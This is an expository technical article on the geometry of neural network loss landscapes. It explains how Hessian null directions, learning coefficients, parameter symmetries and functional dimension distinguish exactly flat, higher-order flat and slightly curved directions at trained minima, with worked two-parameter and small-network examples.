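# Telling exact flat directions, higher-order flat directions and small curvature apart in trained neural networks

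## What a zero Hessian eigenvalue leaves undecided

Training a neural network adjusts its d parameters w, the weights and biases, to reduce a loss function L(w), a single number that measures how badly the network fits its data. Ideally training ends at a local minimum, a point w* from which no small change of the parameters lowers the loss. How the loss rises around w* affects, for example, which weights an engineer can delete and how coarsely the others can be rounded.

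The usual instrument for studying this is the Hessian, the d×d matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. It is symmetric, so it has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and each comes with an eigenvalue h, the curvature along it. A step of length t along an eigenvector changes the loss by

½·h·t² + (terms in t³, t⁴ and higher).

At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, because the loss would fall along their eigenvectors. If the Hessian has rank r, then r of its d eigenvalues are positive, and the eigenvectors of the other d − r span the null directions, in which the curvature is exactly zero. When the loss is expanded in the distance t along a null direction, the t³ term must also be zero, because it would otherwise lower the loss on one side of the minimum. The t⁴ term is therefore the first that could raise the loss along the line, and the Hessian doesn't determine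 whether that term is zero.

The Hessian of a neural network has many eigenvalues at or near zero. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians for networks small enough to allow it. They trained networks of ReLU units (a ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise) on 1000 images of handwritten digits. They also trained networks of 18 to 434 parameters on a toy problem, two Gaussian clouds of points in the plane centred at (1,1) and (−1,−1). After training, the eigenvalues formed a large bulk around zero, with a few big ones isolated from it. In the toy problem there were two isolated eigenvalues, and enlarging the network added only to the bulk. Widening the clouds so that they overlapped more made the isolated eigenvalues grow. The paper concludes that the Hessian is very singular and that theory which assumes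 an invertible Hessian needs revising. It also notes that training had stopped where the gradient was small (of order 10⁻⁴ in the toy problem) but not zero, and that some small negative eigenvalues remained, so the endpoints were not strictly minima.

A spike at zero in a histogram of Hessian eigenvalues does not show how many of them are exactly zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier paper with a similar title, answers this for the smallest toy network, which has 18 parameters and is trained on the two clouds. At a family of global minima that training regularly reached, 12 of the 18 eigenvalues are exactly zero and 6 are positive. Too little data cannot explain these zeros, because the analysis uses the expected loss over the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample. Arjevani also reports that, in general, large null spaces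 persist when samples outnumber parameters. For most networks no such analysis exists, and a computed eigenvalue of 10⁻⁹ could mean several things.

A zero Hessian eigenvalue could mean that the direction is exactly flat, which means it is tangent to a set of parameters that all have the same loss. This set may curve, so the loss can still change along a straight line in that direction. For example, the loss (y − x²)² is zero everywhere on the parabola y = x². The x-direction is exactly flat at the origin because it is tangent to this parabola, but the loss rises as x⁴ along the x-axis.

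The loss may also rise, but too slowly to affect the second derivatives. In a higher-order direction, it grows as the fourth power of the distance or more slowly, even after the other parameters readjust. The simplest example is y⁴, whose second derivative at zero is zero.

The curvature may also be positive but tiny. The loss then has an ordinary quadratic minimum along that direction, and counting the direction as null is a measurement error. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) argue in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that most of the bulk of the Hessian spectrum comes from such directions, which remain when the network's nonlinearity weakly breaks exact symmetries.

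Even a perfect count of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues would only separate directions with small curvature from flat ones, without showing which of the flat directions are exactly flat and which are flat only to higher order. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that the rank gives the number of degenerate dimensions but not the order of their degeneracy, so a quartic direction and a completely flat one count the same.

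### The learning coefficient

A quantity that does depend on the order comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same behaviour. Take a small ball around w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of those parameters in it whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks with it, according to the law

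V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls λ "local" because it belongs to one particular minimum. The paper also interprets λ in bits. When m = 1, halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the parameters to within half the error takes about λ more bits. The theorem behind the law requires an analytic loss, one that equals its own Taylor series near each point, and the losses of ReLU networks need not be analytic.

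Lau and colleagues, following Watanabe, call a statistical model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. This matrix measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small parameter changes. It equals the Hessian of the expected log loss where the model reproduces the true distribution exactly. A single minimum is regular if r = d, meaning all Hessian eigenvalues are positive, and singular if r < d.

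At a regular minimum, the region where the excess loss is below a small ε is approximately an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/h), one for each eigenvalue h. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 whatever the curvatures are. At a singular minimum, λ is smaller than d/2 by an amount that depends on how the loss behaves along the null directions, and the Hessian's rank alone only sets bounds on it. According to *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the set of optimal parameters in a singular model may have positive dimension, or the excess loss may vanish at different rates in different directions. Exact and higher-order flat directions both make a minimum singular, while a direction with small positive curvature does not.

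### Four losses with two parameters

Four functions of two parameters, x and y, show that the rank of the Hessian does not determine λ. Each has a minimum of zero at the origin. Both parameters range from −1 to 1 so that V(ε), which is an area here, stays finite.

For L = x², the condition L ≤ ε means |x| ≤ √ε, with y free. The region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, so V(ε) = 4√ε and λ = 1/2, with y contributing nothing to λ.

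For L = x² + y⁴ the region is an oval. At a given y, the values of x run from −√(ε − y⁴) to √(ε − y⁴), and y itself runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). Hence

V(ε) = ∫ 2·√(ε − y⁴) dy.

Substitute y = ε^(1/4)·s. The root becomes ε^(1/2)·√(1 − s⁴), and dy becomes ε^(1/4)·ds. The powers of ε come out of the integral:

V(ε) = ε^(3/4) · 2·∫ √(1 − s⁴) ds, with s from −1 to 1.

The remaining factor is a constant, about 3.50, so λ = 3/4. The quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to this exponent and the quartic direction contributes 1/4. Hoogland and colleagues give the same contributions for separate quadratic and quartic directions in general, and 0 for an unused parameter.

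For L = x² + δy² with δ > 0, the region is an ellipse with half-axes √ε and √(ε/δ), which fits into the square once ε ≤ δ. Its area is πε/√δ, so λ = 1 and δ affects only the constant factor π/√δ.

The last loss, L = x²y², behaves least like a bowl. It is zero on both axes, and L ≤ ε means |x·y| ≤ a, where a = √ε. By symmetry V(ε) is four times the area in the quarter with x and y both positive. There, for x below a, every y up to 1 qualifies, which gives an area a. For x between a and 1, y can go up to a/x, which gives ∫ (a/x) dx = a·log(1/a). Adding the two pieces and putting √ε back in,

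V(ε) = 4·(a + a·log(1/a)) = 4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the logarithm arises because the two lines cross. This agrees with a rule from Lau and colleagues. For a product of even powers x^(2k)·y^(2l), λ is the smaller of 1/(2k) and 1/(2l), and m is 2 if the two are equal.

| Loss | Rank at the origin | Growth along the x-axis | Growth along the y-axis | V(ε) for small ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
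| x² | 1 | second power | none | 4√ε | 1/2 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | second power | fourth power | 3.50·ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| x² + δy², δ > 0 | 2 | second power | second power, coefficient δ | πε/√δ | 1 |
| x²y² | 0 | none | none | 4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)) | 1/2, with m = 2 |

The first two losses have identical Hessians at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but different learning coefficients λ. No method that uses only the Hessian at the minimum can tell them apart, however precise it is. The first and last losses have the same λ but Hessians of different rank, so λ does not determine the rank either.

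The last row also shows that testing eigenvectors one at a time can miss exactly flat directions. The whole plane is null at the origin, so any two perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors, and a numerical routine may return the two diagonals. The loss at distance t along a diagonal is t⁴/4, so the minimum looks quartic in both directions even though two exactly flat lines pass through it. More generally, Arjevani notes that exactly flat vectors form a cone, which is closed under scaling but not necessarily under addition, whereas the null directions of the Hessian always form a linear subspace.

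The Hessians of x² and x² + δy² differ in rank, but whether a measurement can distinguish the two functions depends on its resolution, the smallest loss difference it can detect. At ε = 1000δ, the areas of the two low-loss regions differ by less than 0.02%, because the δy² term never exceeds δ inside the square. At ε = δ the second region has 79% of the area of the first, and at ε = δ/100 it has less than 8%. A measurement whose resolution stays well above δ will give λ = 1/2 for both.

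*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) builds this dependence on scale into the definition. It drops the limit ε → 0 and uses λ(ε), the slope of log V against log ε at a chosen loss scale. For x² + δy², this slope is close to 1/2 when ε is far above δ, and it is 1 below δ. The paper's own example is L = c²w² + w⁴ with c small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴ (the paper prints the changeover as c^(1/4)). The slope is 1/4 for ε far above c⁴, as for a pure quartic, and 1/2 far below it. A regular direction can therefore look exactly flat or quartic, depending on the other terms in the loss and the scale ε. Logarithmic factors in V also distort the slope, but less. For x²y², the slope at ε = 10⁻⁶ is 0.44, still short of its limit of 0.5.

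The size of δ depends partly on the units of the parameters, but whether the curvature is zero does not. Substituting u = √δ·y turns x² + δy² into x² + u², but no smooth, invertible change of variables does this for x² + y⁴. Arjevani states that the Hessian's null space does not depend on how one measures lengths in parameter space, while its nonzero eigenvalues do. Lau and colleagues prove that the learning coefficient is also unchanged by smooth, invertible changes of variables. This is a reason to prefer it to older measures of flatness based on the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. For x² + δy², the determinant is 4δ, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity as δ goes to zero.

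### What depends on the answer

The shape of the loss in nearly flat directions affects the effective number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models, penalizes a model with d parameters by (d/2)·log n for n data points. For singular models, Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with λ, so the effective number of parameters is 2λ. This number is 1, 1.5, 2 and 1 for the four losses. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) instead uses the Hessian's eigenvalues to count the parameters "determined by the data", and treats the loss as constant in directions with eigenvalues near zero. By that count, the first three losses all have one effective parameter if δ is small enough.

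The right parameter count for x² + δy² depends on the amount of data. With n examples, Bayesian inference can resolve differences in average loss of about 1/n, so at δ = 10⁻⁶ the parameter y starts to count at roughly a million examples. A parameter along an exactly flat direction never counts, however much data there is.

Whether a direction is exactly flat, higher-order flat or slightly curved also determines how far one can move a model along it and how much the loss rises. Suppose someone wants to shift y in order to merge two networks or set a weight to zero. If the direction is exactly flat, the shift leaves the loss unchanged, provided it follows the flat set. Otherwise the increase depends on the distance, and ranking directions by their Hessian eigenvalues can give the wrong order. Compare y⁴ with δy² for δ = 10⁻⁴. At y = 0.001 the quartic raises the loss by 10⁻¹² and the quadratic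 by 10⁻¹⁰, but at y = 1 the increases are 1 and 10⁻⁴. Someone going by curvature alone would pick the quartic direction, which raises the loss more for any shift larger than 0.01.

Compression raises the same issue, because rounding a weight moves it. Suppose the loss may rise by about ε = 2⁻²⁰, roughly one millionth. In the first three losses, x must then be accurate to within 2⁻¹⁰, which takes ten bits. If the loss is exactly flat in y, y needs no bits. If it has a y⁴ term, y must be accurate to within 2⁻⁵, which takes five bits. With a term δy² and δ = 2⁻¹⁰, y also needs five bits at this tolerance. At a tolerance of 2⁻⁴⁰, y needs ten bits with the quartic term and fifteen with the quadratic one.

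*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares the volume of a rounding cell with V(ε) and obtains about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter. For L = x² at ε = 2⁻²⁰ this gives five bits, which is correct only as the average of the ten bits x needs and the zero bits the other parameter needs. A grid with five bits for each parameter would leave x far too imprecise. The paper presents the volume comparison as a surrogate for the stricter requirement that the whole cell lie inside the low-loss region.

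Their experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. They rounded the weights of the Pythia models, open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and looked for the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, that number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). The fits leave out some checkpoints, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the linear relation is only between two measurements. Both measurements also have finite resolution. A loss increase of 0.5 is very far from the limit ε → 0, so directions of small positive curvature will look flat in such a test.

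## Exact flat directions: symmetries and other sets of equivalent weights

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Doubling every weight leading into the unit, along with its bias, and halving every weight leading out therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Any other positive factor also works, so a curve of equivalent weights runs through the trained weights, and its tangent there is an exact flat direction.

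This is an example of a continuous symmetry. In general, a continuous symmetry of the loss is a family of transformations φ(α, w), depending smoothly on a number α, with φ(0, w) = w and

L(φ(α, w)) = L(w) for every α and every w.

The symmetry generator g(w) is the derivative of φ with respect to α at α = 0, that is, the direction in which the weights start to move. Differentiating the equation above with respect to α gives ∇L·g = 0, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. This holds at every w, so it can be differentiated again, this time with respect to w. The product rule then gives

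H·g = −(∂g)ᵀ∇L,

where H is the Hessian and ∂g is the matrix of derivatives of g. Kühn and Rosenow, who take this identity from earlier work, point out what follows from it. Wherever the gradient vanishes, H·g = 0, so a nonzero generator is an eigenvector with eigenvalue exactly zero.

### A network with two weights

The network f(x) = a·b·x, trained with squared error to output 1 at x = 1, has loss (ab − 1)². Its minima are the points with ab = 1, which form a hyperbola. The loss is symmetric under a → ca, b → b/c with c > 0. Writing c = e^α and differentiating with respect to α at α = 0 gives the generator g = (a, −b).

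The second derivatives of the loss are 2b² for a, 2a² for b, and 4ab − 2 for the mixed term. At the minimum (1, 1) the Hessian is therefore

[[2, 2], [2, 2]],

with eigenvalue 4 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1). The null direction is the generator at that point, and it is tangent to the hyperbola. (The loss does rise along the straight line in this direction, because the hyperbola bends away from it.) At another minimum (c, 1/c) the eigenvalues are 0 and 2(c² + 1/c²). Moving from c = 1 to c = 10 raises the positive one from 4 to about 200, although the network computes the same function at both points.

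Away from the minima, the zero eigenvalue disappears. At (2, 2), the gradient is (12, 12) and the Hessian is [[8, 14], [14, 8]], which has curvature −6 along (1, −1). The loss is still constant along the curve ab = 4, but the curve bends and the gradient is nonzero. The identity H·g = −(∂g)ᵀ∇L fully accounts for this curvature, since both sides equal (−12, 12).

The same thing happens on a small scale when training stops early. For a rescaling symmetry, ∂g is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, −1 and 0, so H·g is no longer than the gradient, and H must have an eigenvalue within |∇L|/|g| of zero. With a generator of length 1 and a gradient of length 10⁻⁴, about where Sagun, Bottou and LeCun stopped training, a symmetry could produce a positive or negative eigenvalue of size up to 10⁻⁴. Some of the small negative eigenvalues they found may have arisen this way.

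The Gauss-Newton matrix F does not have this problem. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters for one input, and let B be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then F is the average of JᵀBJ over the data, and the Hessian is F plus a residual part that contains the second derivatives of the outputs. If a symmetry leaves the network's function unchanged, then J·g = 0 for every input, so F·g = 0 at every parameter setting, whether or not training has converged. At (2, 2) in the example, F is [[8, 8], [8, 8]], which sends (1, −1) to zero. The −6 comes entirely from the residual part, [[0, 6], [6, 0]].

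### How many symmetries real layers have

ReLU networks have one rescaling symmetry per hidden unit. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the same count for Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope smaller than one instead of setting them to zero.

Linear networks have far more exact flat directions than ReLU networks. In a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ by MW₁ and W₂ by W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix M. With N inputs and N hidden units, M has N² independent entries, so the symmetry has N² generators. Kühn and Rosenow group them into N rescalings, which come from diagonal matrices, and N² − N rotations and hyperbolic rotations, which mix hidden units. With N = 20 and three outputs, the network has 460 weights, 400 null directions and 60 positive eigenvalues.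 Replacing the linear units by ReLU units preserves only the 20 rescalings exactly, and the other 380 directions acquire a small curvature.

Depth doesn't change the rank much. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) gives an exact formula for the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix F of a linear network of any depth under squared loss. Let s be the rank of the input covariance, K the number of outputs, and q the smallest of s, K and the hidden widths. If every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, the rank of F is q(s + K − q). For 20 inputs and three outputs this is 3·20 = 60, as above. Widening the hidden layer from 20 to 100 units adds 1,840 weights and the same number of null directions. Narrowing it to two units leaves 46 weights and a rank of 42.

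The softmax function, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, is another source of symmetry. Adding the same number to all its inputs doesn't change the probabilities, so neither does adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix. This gives one generator for each unit in the last hidden layer, and one more if the output layer has biases. These generators don't depend on w, so ∂g = 0, and the identity makes them null directions of the Hessian wherever it exists. Arjevani proves this for classifiers with two outputs. If the last hidden layer has h units and the output layer has biases, the Hessian has at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues at any such point, whatever the layers below look like.

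*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects the known symmetries of common layers. At generic weights, each symmetry gives as many null directions as its transformation has continuous parameters.

| Part of the network | Transformation | Exact flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU hidden unit | incoming weights and bias times c, outgoing weights divided by c | 1 |
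| Two-layer linear network with h hidden units, at most as many as inputs | W₁ → MW₁, W₂ → W₂M⁻¹ | h² |
| Softmax output on h hidden units | same vector added to every row of the last weight matrix | h, or h + 1 with biases |
| Unit followed by batch normalization | incoming weights times c | 1 |
| Attention head with key size k and value size v | invertible matrix between queries and keys, another between values and output | k² + v² |
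| tanh unit | sign flip of incoming and outgoing weights | 0 |
| Any hidden layer of identical units | permutation of the units | 0 |

Attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions, has linear symmetries. A layer with 12 heads of size 64 has 4·768² ≈ 2.36 million weights, and its symmetries give 12·(64² + 64²) = 98,304 exact flat directions, about 4% of the number of weights.

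Permutation symmetries give no flat directions because they are discrete. Swapping two hidden units moves the weights to a different point with the same loss, but no continuous family of swaps connects the two points, so there is no α to differentiate with respect to. A layer with h units has h! such copies of each minimum, and the existence of the other copies does not affect the Hessian at any one of them. Sign flips of tanh units are also discrete and give no flat directions.

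Architectural symmetries give ordinary ReLU networks few exact flat directions. Kühn and Rosenow trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units to classify CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. It has 410,880 weights and no biases. The rescalings supply 256 exact flat directions and the softmax shift another 128, together less than 0.1% of the parameters. Exact architectural symmetries therefore can't explain most of the near-zero eigenvalues of such a network. A linear network with the same shape has 383,232 exact flat directions.

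### Flatness at particular weights or on particular data

Some exact flat directions exist only at special weights. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights and biases, they always have the same output, so shifting outgoing weight from one to the other doesn't change the function. This works for any activation function, including tanh. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights don't affect the function. Neither case is a symmetry of the whole parameter space, because the same move at other weights changes the function.

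Inactive ReLU units are a common source of exact flat directions. If a unit's input is negative on every training example, the unit outputs zero on all of them and continues to do so after any small change to its weights. Such a unit with n incoming weights, a bias and m outgoing weights has n + m + 1 exact flat directions, whereas rescaling gives an active unit one. However, a first-layer unit may be inactive only on the training data, and a new example could activate it.

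Flatness that depends on the data can also arise when every unit is active. Suppose we fit the line f(x) = ax + b to the single point x = 1, y = 1. The loss is (a + b − 1)², and its Hessian is [[2, 2], [2, 2]], with null direction (1, −1). The product network f(x) = abx has loss (ab − 1)² on the same point, and its Hessian at a = b = 1 is the same matrix. If we add a second point, x = 2, y = 2, and average the two squared errors, the Hessian for the line has eigenvalues of about 6.85 and 0.15, so it no longer has a flat direction. The Hessian for the product network at (1, 1) has eigenvalues 10 and 0, and adding more data will not remove the zero eigenvalue.

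In general, a network with K outputs has a matrix J with K rows, so each example contributes a term of rank at most K to F. With n examples,

rank F ≤ n·K,

and F has at least d − nK null directions. For softmax outputs, K − 1 can replace K. If the nK rows of all the matrices J are linearly independent, the weights that give the same outputs on all n examples form a smooth surface of dimension d − nK, by the implicit function theorem. The null directions are then exactly flat for the training loss. If the rows are dependent, some null directions may only be flat to higher order.

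Arjevani objects that this bound cannot explain the large null spaces that persist when samples outnumber parameters, because it is vacuous once nK reaches d. It is vacuous for the CIFAR-10 network, where 50,000 training images times nine effective outputs gives 450,000, more than the network's 410,880 weights. The bound also applies only to F, and Arjevani finds large null spaces at points where the residual part of the Hessian is not negligible.

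Kühn and Rosenow estimated how much of the flatness comes from the data in a linear version of their CIFAR-10 network. They rescaled the 100 input directions with the most variance to unit variance and treated the rest as having zero variance. By this count, 26,748 null directions came from the data and 383,232 from the architecture. The ratio of about 1 to 14 depends on the cutoff between input directions treated as varying and those treated as constant, and on removing the nonlinearity.

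### Orbit and transverse flat directions

Arjevani sorts exact flat directions by their relation to the symmetries of the loss. The orbit of w is the set of all points obtained by applying the symmetries to w. A flat direction tangent to the orbit is an orbit direction, and any other flat direction is transverse.

If the gradient is zero at a point, it is zero along the point's whole orbit, so the orbit directions there are always null directions of the Hessian. Transverse directions along which the loss is constant are guaranteed to be null only at a local minimum or maximum. For example, x² − y² is zero along the lines y = x and y = −x, but its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so it has no null direction.

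One of Arjevani's examples shows where transverse directions come from. It is a bias-free version of the toy network from Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and two outputs. At the minima that training reached, 8 of the 12 Hessian eigenvalues are zero. Rescaling the four hidden units gives four of these flat directions, and the softmax shift gives two. The other two are transverse, and each changes one negative weight in the second layer. The two first-layer units are never active together, so when the unit feeding the negative weight is active, the target unit's total input is negative and it outputs zero, whatever the weight's size. When the feeding unit is inactive, the weight is multiplied by zero. The weight can therefore change freely as long as it stays negative.

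Larger networks can have many more transverse directions than orbit directions. Arjevani analyses a network with h inputs, two hidden layers of h ReLU units and one output, at weights where the second layer's weights W₂ and biases b₂ are all positive. The second layer's inputs are nonnegative, so its units are always active and the layer is linear. The output therefore depends on W₂ only through the product W₃W₂, where W₃ is the row of h output weights. This product has h entries and W₂ has h², so W₂ can change in h(h − 1) independent directions without changing the output.

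| Change to the weights | Kind | Null directions of F | For h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₂ changes, W₃W₂ stays the same | transverse | h(h − 1) | 9,900 |
| b₂ changes, W₃b₂ stays the same | transverse | h − 1 | 99 |
| b₂ changes, the output bias compensates | transverse | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaling of each hidden unit | orbit | 2h | 200 |
| Total | | h(h + 2) | 10,200 of 20,301 |

The counts hold almost everywhere in this region for any loss function and any data. At least h(h − 1) of the null directions remain null for the Hessian even where the gradient is not zero. Arjevani also studies a regression task with Gaussian inputs, where the target is the sum of the inputs' ReLUs. At its global minima in this region, all h(h + 2) directions are null for the Hessian.

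Arjevani shows that the null space still has h(h + 2) dimensions if some but not all of the second-layer units are inactive at a global minimum of the regression task. Each inactive unit adds h + 2 flat directions, but the active units have h + 2 fewer, because weight can be shifted among fewer of them.

These theorems cover a small part of parameter space. If the h² + h weights and biases of the second layer had random signs, they would all be positive with probability 2^−(h² + h), or 2^−110 for h = 10. The region still contains global minima. The mechanism requires only that units be active together on all the relevant inputs. It is an open question how much of the null space of an ordinary trained network arises this way.

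The mechanism also depends on the activation function. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many transformers, is nowhere exactly linear, so positive weights no longer make the second layer linear. Arjevani computed Hessian spectra for a small classifier with two inputs, two classes and hidden layers of five units, using ReLU and then GELU at the same weights. The transverse directions were null only with ReLU. The theorem on softmax shifts still guarantees six zero eigenvalues out of 57 for the GELU network, and its spectrum was consistent with six.

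### Functional dimension

More data can remove some null directions of the Gauss-Newton matrix but not others. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby et al., 2022) defines a quantity that distinguishes the two. The functional dimension at w is the largest rank, over all finite sets of inputs, of the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. Inputs at which the outputs are not differentiable in the parameters are excluded. If the loss is strictly convex in the outputs, d minus the functional dimension is the number of null directions that would remain with any amount of data.

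Rescaling alone keeps the functional dimension below the number of parameters. The paper's example is a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output, which has seven parameters. At the weights it examines, the functional dimension is 5, the maximum for this architecture. The two missing dimensions match the two rescalings, one for each hidden unit.

The functional dimension can be lower at other weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce hidden symmetries, which are redundancies other than permutations and rescalings. If no layer is narrower than the input layer, a set of parameters with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. According to Zhao and colleagues, hidden symmetries in the paper's experiments became less likely as the input and the layers got wider and more likely as the network got deeper. Counting hidden units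 could therefore seriously underestimate the number of exact flat directions in a deep, narrow network.

Zhao and colleagues also note that the functional dimension can differ between two settings of the weights that compute the same function. The seven-parameter network is large enough to show this. Let its first unit compute ReLU(x), with outgoing weight 1, and let the output bias be 1. The second unit can be useless in two ways:

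- At point A it has incoming weight 0, bias −1 and outgoing weight 1, so it is always off.
- At point B it has incoming weight 1, bias −1 and outgoing weight 0, so it is sometimes on but the output ignores it.

Both networks compute ReLU(x) + 1. At A, no small change to the second unit's three parameters affects the outputs, and the functional dimension is 3. At B, a small change to the second unit's outgoing weight adds a multiple of ReLU(x − 1) to the output, and the functional dimension is 4.

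*On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) proves that, for generic parameters w of ReLU networks with one output, the functional dimension is a lower bound on the persistent pseudodimension, a measure of the network's capacity near w.

### When every null direction is exactly flat

Suppose the minima near w* form a smooth surface of dimension d − r, where r is the rank of the Hessian. Every null direction is then tangent to this surface. Cut across the surface with slices of dimension r. In each slice the loss has an ordinary quadratic minimum, and the part of the slice with excess loss below ε has a volume proportional to ε^(r/2). Adding up the slices multiplies this by the area of the surface, which doesn't depend on ε. Hence V(ε) is proportional to ε^(r/2), and

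λ = r/2.

Near (1, 1), the region where (ab − 1)² < ε is a strip around the hyperbola ab = 1 with width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. The loss x² with a second, unused parameter has the same λ.

A minimum can have exactly flat curves passing through it and still not satisfy λ = r/2. If the two-weight network's target output at x = 1 is 0 instead of 1, the loss becomes (ab)², which is the function x²y² from the previous section. At the origin, where its two lines of minima cross, r/2 = 0 but λ = 1/2. The generator (a, −b) is the zero vector there, so the symmetry supplies no null direction. At any other point on either line, the minima form a smooth curve, the rank r is 1, and λ = r/2 = 1/2.

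For an analytic loss, a minimum with Hessian rank r has a learning coefficient λ of at least r/2. The two are equal only if the nearby minima form a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the Hessian has null directions. Otherwise, the loss rises along some null directions even after the other parameters readjust, which makes λ larger than r/2.

Points A and B both satisfy the condition if the inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the target is ReLU(x) + 1 and the loss is the squared error. The minima near A form a surface of dimension 4, so r = 3 and λ = 3/2. Near B they form a surface of dimension 3, so r = 4 and λ = 2. The two surfaces belong to one connected set of minima. Starting from B, lowering the second unit's incoming weight to 0 while its outgoing weight is still 0, and then raising the outgoing weight to 1, leads to A without changing the loss. As ε shrinks, the volume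 of low-loss weights near A exceeds the volume near B by a factor that grows like ε^(−1/2), although the two networks compute the same function.

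## Directions in which the loss grows as the fourth power or more slowly

When the minima near w* do not fill all the null directions, the loss rises more slowly than quadratically along some of them. Suppose the loss is analytic and not constant on some line through w*, and let t be the signed distance from w* along that line. The excess loss is then c·t^p plus higher powers of t, with c ≠ 0. The growth exponent p must be even and c must be positive, because otherwise the loss would fall below its value at w* on at least one side. In a null direction p can't be 2, so it must be 4, 6, 8 or a higher even number.

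A straight line can give the wrong exponent, because adjusting the other parameters may remove the increase in loss along it, as with (y − x²)² earlier. This can be avoided by choosing, for each setting of the d − r null coordinates, the values of the other r coordinates that minimize the loss. The resulting minimum, as a function of the null coordinates, is the reduced loss. Its Taylor series starts at fourth order or later, by the same argument about signs. The learning coefficient λ is r/2 plus the learning coefficient of the reduced loss, so λ is again r/2 if the reduced loss is zero everywhere.

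Fourth-order growth has a simple cause when the loss is a mean squared error and the network fits its targets exactly. A step t changes the output on input x by

t·f₁(x) + t²·f₂(x) + …,

and the loss is the mean of the square of this change. If f₁ is zero on every input, the loss starts at t⁴·mean(f₂²). A quartic in the loss is therefore a second-order change in the outputs, and a third-order change in the outputs gives a sixth power.

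If the network fits the data imperfectly, with errors e(x) at w*, the loss becomes the mean of (e + t²·f₂)². This contains the term 2t²·mean(e·f₂), which is ordinary curvature and can have either sign. The behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the changed and trained networks, never has such a term because that difference is zero on every input at w*.

### Two tanh units that do the work of one

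Consider the network

f(x) = a₁·tanh(w₁x) + a₂·tanh(w₂x),

with data that come from a single unit c·tanh(wx), where c and w are nonzero. The network fits exactly if w₁ = w₂ = w and a₁ + a₂ = c. Take such a point with a₁ and a₂ both nonzero. The units have merged, in the sense that together they act as one.

Now change all four parameters a little. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the changes in w₁ and w₂, and let a₁ and a₂ stand for the new output weights. Expanding tanh around wx gives

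f(x) − c·tanh(wx) = A·tanh(wx) + B·x·tanh′(wx) + ½·C·x²·tanh″(wx) + …

where

- A = a₁ + a₂ − c is the change in total output weight,
- B = a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ is the first-order effect of changing the input weights,
- C = a₁ε₁² + a₂ε₂².

Let u = ε₁ − ε₂, the amount by which the two input weights have moved apart, and let S = a₁ + a₂. Solving for the two changes gives ε₁ = (B + a₂u)/S and ε₂ = (B − a₁u)/S. When we put these into C, the terms in B·u cancel:

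C = (B² + a₁a₂u²)/S.

The B² is negligible next to the B that already appears at first order. So the outputs respond to A and B at first order and to u only at second order. If the data contain enough different inputs to tell the functions tanh(wx), x·tanh′(wx) and x²·tanh″(wx) apart (three inputs can be enough), the loss stays within constant factors of

A² + B² + u⁴.

The fourth coordinate is the split of the total c between a₁ and a₂. When A = B = u = 0, changing the split shifts outgoing weight between identical units, which leaves the loss exactly unchanged, as in the previous section. The Hessian therefore has rank r = 2 with d = 4. The loss is exactly flat along one of its two null directions and grows as the fourth power along the other.

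The region with loss below ε has width of order √ε in A and in B, ε^(1/4) in u, and a fixed length along the split. Its volume is of order ε^(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4), so

λ = 5/4 and m = 1.

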